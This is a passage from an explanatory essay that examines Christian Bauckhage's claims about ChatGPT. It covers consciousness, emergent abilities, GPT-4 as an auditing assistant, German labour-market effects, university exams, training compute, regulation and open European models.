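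Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues offered a more cautious approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They agree with Bauckhage that what a language model says about itself is unreliable because it has learned to imitate people, so they look at how a system is built. They derive 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness and check which ones a system has. According to one theory, consciousness requires signals to loop back to earlier stages of processing. A transformer computes each new word in a single pass from the first layer to the last, so it lacks such loops within a step, although every word it writes becomes part of its next input. According to another theory, consciousness requires a limited "workspace" that makes selected information available to many specialised parts of the system at once.

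Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one that has the indicators. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough to be conscious. Some philosophers and neuroscientists reject this assumption, for example because they think consciousness needs a living body. On that view, Bauckhage's "just is not" would be correct for every computer program, but he would have to defend the view first.

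German researchers discussed the same problem at the Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), a press briefing held in August, a week after the release of GPT-5. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI ethics in Stuttgart, described fine-tuning a language model on false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. When his group then asked the model about itself, its answers described its behaviour as deceptive, although it had been given no examples of such a description. This is harder to explain as simple copying than any of ChatGPT's answers to Bauckhage. It shows that a model can have some correct information about its own behaviour, but it does not settle whether the model experiences anything. Michael Franke, a professor of linguistics in Tübingen, said that he would always qualify talk of awareness in these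 systems, because they seem aware but he does not know whether they are.

Hagendorff also gave a practical reason to worry about the tendency to humanise chatbots, which Bauckhage describes. People can hardly avoid doing it, he said, so they trust chatbots and may carelessly reveal sensitive personal information. Companies can exploit this whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

### Against those who dismiss AI

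Two weeks after arguing against belief in a conscious chatbot, Bauckhage wrote a post about the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. In early 2023 the media were full of reports about ChatGPT's wrong answers, which usually concluded that modern AI was "still a fluke" and its disruptive potential exaggerated. He considered the observations valid but the conclusion shortsighted. He did not play down the errors, and described in the same post how ChatGPT had fooled him with a quantum program.

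Both his arguments concern people who generalised from a few striking conversations, Lemoine from impressive ones and the sceptical journalists from silly ones. A wrong answer shows that a program is unreliable at that task, but it is little evidence of how useful the program is elsewhere or how good its successor will be.

In the Bavarian slides, Bauckhage has an imaginary listener object that ChatGPT isn't really that great. He agrees, then adds that GPT-4, o3 and DeepSeek are much better. He had good reason to argue from the trend of improving models, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have since confirmed. The argument was weaker in February 2023, when he relied mostly on his expectation that experts would soon fix the errors.

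### "Emergent" problem-solving

In the same slides, Bauckhage says one reason language models are so disruptive is their "emergent" problem-solving abilities. He does not define the word there, and researchers use it in two ways. In the looser sense, an ability is emergent if a model has it without being trained for it specifically. The examples in his talk, such as GPT-4 sorting the figures in a financial report after a single worked example, fit this sense. Jason Wei and colleagues used a stricter definition in their 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. By that definition, small models lack an emergent ability and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results.

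The main objection concerns the stricter sense. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If only a completely correct answer counts, the expected score is p¹⁰:

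| p | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but a graph of the right-hand column makes it look useless for a long time and then suddenly capable. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, much of the jump disappeared.

One reply is that a partly correct answer is often useless to the user. An accountant can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump in the right-hand column is real for her, even if its cause is gradual. There is also evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their errors in next-word prediction fell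 below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The looser sense is enough for Bauckhage's purpose, because an office worker cares whether a model can do a task that nobody programmed into it, not whether the ability appeared suddenly. But this sense can be hard to apply, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders often can't tell whether a model learned a skill without specific training. The worked example in his financial prompt also shows the model what to do, though using one example so well is itself a remarkable ability. Hagendorff named learning from a few examples as one of the emergent abilities.

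### The synapse chart

Near the end of the Bavarian talk, Bauckhage shows a forecast that he dates to 2016, with the words "we will yet see incredible things" in the heading. The idea is to treat a neural network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, as artificial synapses (connections between nerve cells) and to predict when a network will have as many as a human brain. The horizontal axis runs from 2016 to 2030. The vertical axis shows the number of synapses, from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with marks for a bee, a mouse, a cat and a human. Each step is a factor of ten, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

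His own table of language models gives an idea of the pace. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion in 2023 according to an estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. That is roughly ten times as many in three years. At this rate a model would reach 10¹⁴ parameters, a common estimate for the synapses in a human brain, around 2028, and 10¹⁵ around 2031. (The calculation is not on his slides.)

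Reaching that number would be weak evidence of what the model can do. A parameter is a single number that stays fixed after training, while a synapse keeps changing and its effect depends on timing and chemistry. Size alone also doesn't determine ability. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on over four times as much text as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla needed about the same amount of computation and was better on most tasks. Similarly, in Bauckhage's table, DeepSeek V3 has little more than a third of the parameters he gives for GPT-4 and needed about a seventh of the computation, yet he counts both among the models that are much better than ChatGPT.

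Beside the chart, Bauckhage quotes the physicist Albert Bartlett, who regretted that people do not understand the exponential function. He uses the quotation to prepare his audience for rapid progress. But Bartlett lectured on population and energy, and argued that steady growth can't continue for long in a finite world, so the quotation is also a warning against extrapolating the chart's trend.

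The next slide begins with "but we must not forget that" and contrasts "Natur" with "Technologie". The contrast makes the synapse chart less useful as a measure, because a network need not resemble a brain in the way the count suggests, but it does not limit what machines can do. Hagendorff compared brains and language models to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but by completely different mechanisms.

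### Do language models lead to general AI?

The Lamarr Institute introduced the blog series in *Talking about ChatGPT* by asking whether the world was witnessing "the birth of a strong AI". The term can mean a machine with a mind, or one with general intelligence like a human's. In his posts, Bauckhage denies that ChatGPT has a mind, but on general intelligence he says only that it was not yet very intelligent. In a September 2025 interview with the University of Bonn, he places himself "in the optimistic camp", by which he means that AI can make life easier for people who use it cleverly. He gives no forecast there for general AI or for a superintelligence that would surpass humans.

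The researchers at the Science Media Center's briefing a month earlier were more specific, and they disagreed. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI in Aachen, defined general AI as covering the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence. He thought current systems were very far from that, and he saw no way for scaling or gradual improvement to make language models good at rigorous logical reasoning. He thought general AI might be possible in principle, but that its sudden arrival would be catastrophic for an unprepared society.

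Franke saw language models as a step towards an alien kind of machine intelligence. He described a small model that had learned chess from sequences of moves and could identify the pieces' positions and possible moves. A person who plays chess can learn an invented new piece from two or three examples, he said, whereas such a model would need almost complete retraining. He expected general AI to require deep conceptual changes and saw a possible route in combining language models with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules. Bauckhage's institute takes a similar hybrid approach.

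Hagendorff was not so sure about the chess piece, since large models can already learn some rules from a few examples. He warned against treating today's weaknesses as permanent. The proofs of 2026 have supported him rather than Hoos on logical reasoning, but they do not settle whether language models will cover everything in Hoos's definition.

The claims on the other side have grown too. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said that "we are now in the singularity", a term for the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel called this picture deceptive and pointed out that OpenAI is one of the companies pushing AI development hardest.

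## What he expects for office work, universities and control of the models

Bauckhage based his forecast for office work on parts of an auditor's job that GPT-4 could already do in 2023, and it doesn't depend on general AI. His group at Fraunhofer IAIS was building software for such tasks with the auditing firm PwC, so it had specialised models to compare GPT-4 with.

### GPT-4 as an auditor's assistant

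In the key-figure example from the Cologne lecture, GPT-4 had to decide which numbers in a long passage mattered, name them and match the amounts to years. One of its results was the loss on an investment portfolio if interest rates rose by one percentage point, which was $4.9 billion for 2018 and $2.8 billion for 2019. The passage mentions 2019 first, but GPT-4 began with 2018, as the worked example had done. *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports* (2022) describes KPI-Check, the group's existing program for such figures, which finds figures with the same meaning in a German report and checks them against each other.

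In the Bavarian talk, Bauckhage added an example in which GPT-4 found a contradiction. The prompt started with two easy examples of contradictions, one about a blonde person with brown hair, followed by four paragraphs about a company. According to the first paragraph, the company increased its capital in March 2020 by offering 5,000 new shares. According to the third, its equity stayed at $10 million throughout 2020. GPT-4 picked out these two paragraphs and explained the conflict.

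Deußer, Pielka and colleagues, including Bauckhage, made up the two sentences as an illustration in *Contradiction Detection in Financial Reports*. Strictly, both could be true, since a loss of the same size would cancel out the new capital, but an auditor would certainly ask about them.

For the same paper, the group trained a specialised model with 355 million parameters. PwC's auditors labelled 640 pairs of statements. Real contradictions are rare in published reports, so for 145 pairs the auditors wrote one themselves. The best of 24 variants reached an F1 score of 89.55% on the test pairs. This score combines precision P, the share of reported contradictions that are real, with recall R, the share of real contradictions that the model finds:

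F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The published percentages fit a test set with 34 contradictions, of which the model found 30 while raising three false alarms.

In December 2023, half a year after the Cologne lecture, Deußer, Leonhard and colleagues (2023) reported in *Uncovering Inconsistencies and Contradictions in Financial Reports Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored 93.24% on the 126 test pairs without any examples or special training. This supports Bauckhage's claim that GPT-4 beat the specialised models, but the lead amounts to only about two pairs. The two scores may also not be directly comparable, because GPT-4's recall was 93.47%, which no whole number out of 34 can produce, so it must be some kind of average.

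GPT-4 did much worse on contradictions that annotators had planted in ten published reports. For example, they changed a chairman to a janitor and had two products account for 60% and 50% of revenue. Even when the prompt held only the relevant paragraphs, F1 was 46.51% for reports under international accounting rules and 55.67% for those under German law. Everything GPT-4 reported was a real contradiction, so these scores imply that it found only about 30% and 39% of the planted ones. Adding neighbouring paragraphs made its results worse.

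Whole reports pose another problem. One with 261 paragraphs, the average in the third test, has 261 × 260 / 2 = 33,930 pairs to compare. For 30 reports this would have cost up to $68,471 with GPT-4. Deußer and colleagues therefore grouped similar paragraphs first, which brought the maximum below $400. Auditors then rated what GPT-4 reported:

| Auditors' verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 23 |
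| Ambiguous wording that could pass for one | 75 |
| Reasonable suspicion, but missing context resolves it | 70 |
| GPT-4 misunderstood the subject | 50 |
| Unusable | 42 |

The 23 real contradictions are remarkable because other auditors had already approved these reports. But over a third of GPT-4's findings were unusable or based on misunderstandings, and nobody knows how many contradictions it missed.

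Auditors also have to find the passages that matter for each accounting rule. Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Text Matching for Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, tested systems for this task on ten reports and 1,214 requirements. They measured what share of the right passages appeared in a system's five recommendations. A general-purpose search followed by GPT-4 scored 35%. The group's specialised search model scored 52% by itself, and 58% when GPT-4 chose from its results. GPT-4 saw only the 15 passages that the search had selected, so it could not recover any that the search had missed.

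Bauckhage's claim therefore holds best for short passages that somebody has already selected. For the larger job, the group got its best results by combining both kinds of model. Newer models are better at reading long documents. Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, reports in *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* that the top models in 2026 find over 60% of the inconsistencies in complex documents.

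### Disruption and relief

Bauckhage concluded from these examples in June 2023 that "the market for high-skill white collar jobs is headed for disruption". He gave no date or number of jobs, and he did not specify on his slide whether people would lose their work or do it differently.

By 2025 he sounded milder. He told the Bavarian audience to get used to AI as a tool for office work and learn to use it productively. In the interview with the University of Bonn, he described AI as a major opportunity for the administration, where many tasks follow fixed processes and many employees will soon retire. He said AI could relieve the remaining staff by helping to fill out or check forms. He reassured people who feel unsettled that they don't need to become AI experts, comparing AI to smartphones, which people use without thinking about it.

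The difference is partly due to the audiences, since the interview was aimed at university employees who might worry about their jobs. He had not withdrawn the forecast, and in the Bavarian talk he still called language models disruptive.

The two messages are compatible, but they apply to different people. Suppose an office has 100 employees, 20 of them retire, and AI saves 10% of the work. The office now needs 90 people, so it dismisses nobody but fills only ten of the 20 vacancies. The remaining staff would notice little, but young applicants would find half as many openings. The retirement argument is also strongest where posts would otherwise stay empty, which is not the case at a firm with plenty of applicants.

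### The German labour market up to 2026

So far the German evidence looks much like this example. In October 2026 the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) reported that employment had not slumped in occupations strongly influenced by AI. Among young employees, it found a negative association between AI influence and employment, which was growing but small compared with the effect of the weak economy. Ketheeswaran's *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026) therefore gives a qualified all-clear. In November the ifo Institute also saw first effects on career starters but no mass replacement of workers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ifo* (2026).

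What happens to a job depends on more than whether AI can do its tasks. IWH (2026), an economic research institute in Halle, distinguishes exposure to AI from complementarity, the degree to which AI and human work reinforce each other. When exposure is high, employees tend to become more productive if complementarity is also high, but AI is more likely to replace them if it is low. An auditor who has to judge a suspected contradiction and answer for the result is in a better position than an assistant who only copies figures into a table. Bauckhage's examples show exposure but provide little evidence about complementarity. However, GPT-4's many false alarms suggest that auditors would still have had plenty to do.

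These are also early results. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) found that the share of German establishments using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. Actual use is probably higher, because employees can use it without their employer's knowledge. IAB (2026) cites a finding that 31% of employees in Germany used AI at work in 2025. In another survey, two thirds of establishments did not use AI in the second half of 2025, and 88% of these saw no suitable use for it. The small effect on employment is therefore weak evidence against a larger disruption later. So far, "disruption" describes the prospects of some beginners better than the market for skilled office work as a whole.

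### Exams, teaching and research in Bonn

The University of Bonn set up its AI think tank in 2024 to advise the university's management. Its more than 20 members came from computer science, law, medicine, philosophy, linguistics, the administration and the IT department. The lawyers concentrated on data protection and liability, while the philosophers wanted to examine the nature of intelligence and ethical questions. Bauckhage, their spokesman, reports that they recommended enabling AI in research and teaching rather than banning it. He says people should first try it in "sandbox systems", closed environments that pass no data to third parties.

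He is most definite about exams. When ChatGPT came out, he gave it exercise questions and was astonished that it solved mathematically very difficult ones. He says that if another pandemic forced universities to hold written exams online, they could not do it the way they did in 2022. This sounds more favourable to ChatGPT than his blog posts, which describe several failures, but a student who cheats needs only a passing grade, and an unreliable program may well be good enough for that.

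A supervised exam in a lecture hall would prevent this kind of cheating but would not determine what students should learn. Bauckhage had already said in June 2023 that universities need to rethink exercises and exams, and probably have to revise learning goals and the scope of curricula. He said the think tank generally agreed that Bonn must discuss new curricula, exam formats and forms of academic work. He doesn't propose a particular format in the interview.

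Bauckhage says that because AI can hallucinate, students must learn to check their results as well as to write or program. He considers this ability increasingly important for teachers and examiners too. But checking requires much of the knowledge that students used to acquire by doing the work themselves, and it can be hard even for an expert, as the quantum program that fooled Bauckhage shows.

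The comparison with smartphones is also limited because their users usually notice when a call fails or a map doesn't load, whereas a wrong answer from a language model can look exactly like a right one. People can use one without understanding transformers, but to check its answer they have to know the subject or look it up.

He calls AI "a must-have" for top-level research because many discoveries would be impossible without it. One of his examples is PhenoRob, a Bonn research cluster where scientists develop automated systems that fertilise, irrigate and harvest crops more efficiently. The other is physics, where AI helps analyse huge quantities of data, such as images from the James Webb Space Telescope. Both are good examples of machine learning in general, but they have little to do with chatbots. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that language models are useful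 in research.

### The price of training

Whoever depends on AI for exams, forms and research also depends on the few companies that can afford to train the leading models. Bauckhage illustrates the cost with a table, which he showed in Cologne and later extended for Bavaria. The last column counts the individual arithmetic operations in training:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
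| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2025 | about 671 billion | about 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Both figures for GPT-4 are outside estimates, but the developers published the parameter counts of the other four models. In 2023 Bauckhage cited Wikipedia as his source and put GPT-4 at only about one trillion parameters.

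As a rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word pieces in the training text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion pieces, so C = 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³, very close to the figure in the table. The computation grew about 1.2 million times from GPT-1 to GPT-4 because developers increased N and D together. It grew by a factor of about 200 in the single year between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but by a factor of only about four a year after that.

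DeepSeek V3 needed less computation than GPT-4 partly because it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each word piece. With the 14.8 trillion pieces that DeepSeek reported, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. (Bauckhage's Bavarian table credits the model with about 350 terabytes of training text, which looks too high. At four bytes per piece, 14.8 trillion pieces come to about 60.)

### Regulation and the suspicion of monopoly

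Bauckhage told his Cologne audience that most leading AI systems are proprietary, which he saw as a considerable challenge. He added that current debates about regulation suggested that Silicon Valley "aims at securing monopolies". He didn't name a company or a proposal on his slide, but a month earlier Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models.

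The suspicion makes economic sense. A licence costs roughly the same whether a company has a billion users or a thousand, so it burdens small competitors more. Licensing could also exclude open models if the agency required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. But a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong, and OpenAI did not favour all regulation. The day before the lecture, *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied the EU to weaken its planned AI Act.

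The first argument for regulation is that models can harm people who never chose to use them. If a model helps somebody commit fraud or attack a computer network, most of the harm falls on the victims, so competition alone gives the developer too little reason to prevent such misuse. Outsiders also can't examine a closed model unless the company cooperates. A law can require the company to give them access, which could reduce the secrecy that Bauckhage complains about.

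Lawmakers can spare small developers by setting a threshold. The final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places additional duties on the developer. Based on the numbers in Bauckhage's table, GPT-4 is above the threshold and the other four models are below it. This answers part of his concern, but computation is an imperfect measure of danger, since an efficient model such as DeepSeek V3 can be very capable and stay under the threshold.

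### Open models and Teuken 7B

Bauckhage's solution is open models, which he connects with data security. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, a public authority can run the model on its own computers without having to send its files to an American company. Running a model locally is also one way to build the closed environments that the Bonn think tank recommends.

His group tested how much such a choice might reduce quality. In *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2023) had open and proprietary models judge whether passages from reports comply with accounting rules. Meta's open Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters detected violations better than all the proprietary models. GPT-4 did best across a broad variety of scenarios, particularly in languages other than English, which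 is a serious advantage in a German office.

Teuken 7B, the German model that he names, addresses this weakness. It has seven billion parameters, and its developers trained it on all 24 official languages of the EU. They also adapted the tokenizer, which splits text into word pieces. A tokenizer made for English tends to split long German words into many pieces, and each additional piece requires more computation. But Teuken is a small model. It was trained on about four trillion word pieces, which by the rule of thumb gives 1.7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4.

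Teuken came out of OpenGPT-X, the consortium that the Fraunhofer podcast of February 2023 had presented as an example of what Germany needed. Fraunhofer IAIS now describes OpenGPT-X in the past tense and lists successors it takes part in, including OpenEuroLLM, which is developing the next generation of open multilingual models, and TrustLLM, which is working on a fact-based model that begins with the Germanic languages. Teuken, which Bauckhage recommends, is a product of the institute where he is a lead scientist.

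The podcast's other example was a dedicated AI computing centre. The supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich now provides some of what such a centre would. Fraunhofer IAIS is involved in the AI Factory around it, which is meant to help start-ups and smaller companies develop their own models. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the machine could do the estimated computation for training GPT-4 in about 25 days. But it also serves many other sciences, so it is unlikely to be reserved for a single model for that long.

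The institute is also researching distillation, in which a compact model learns selected abilities from a large one and can then run locally. This would make AI cheaper to use and keep the data in-house, but somebody still has to train the large model first.
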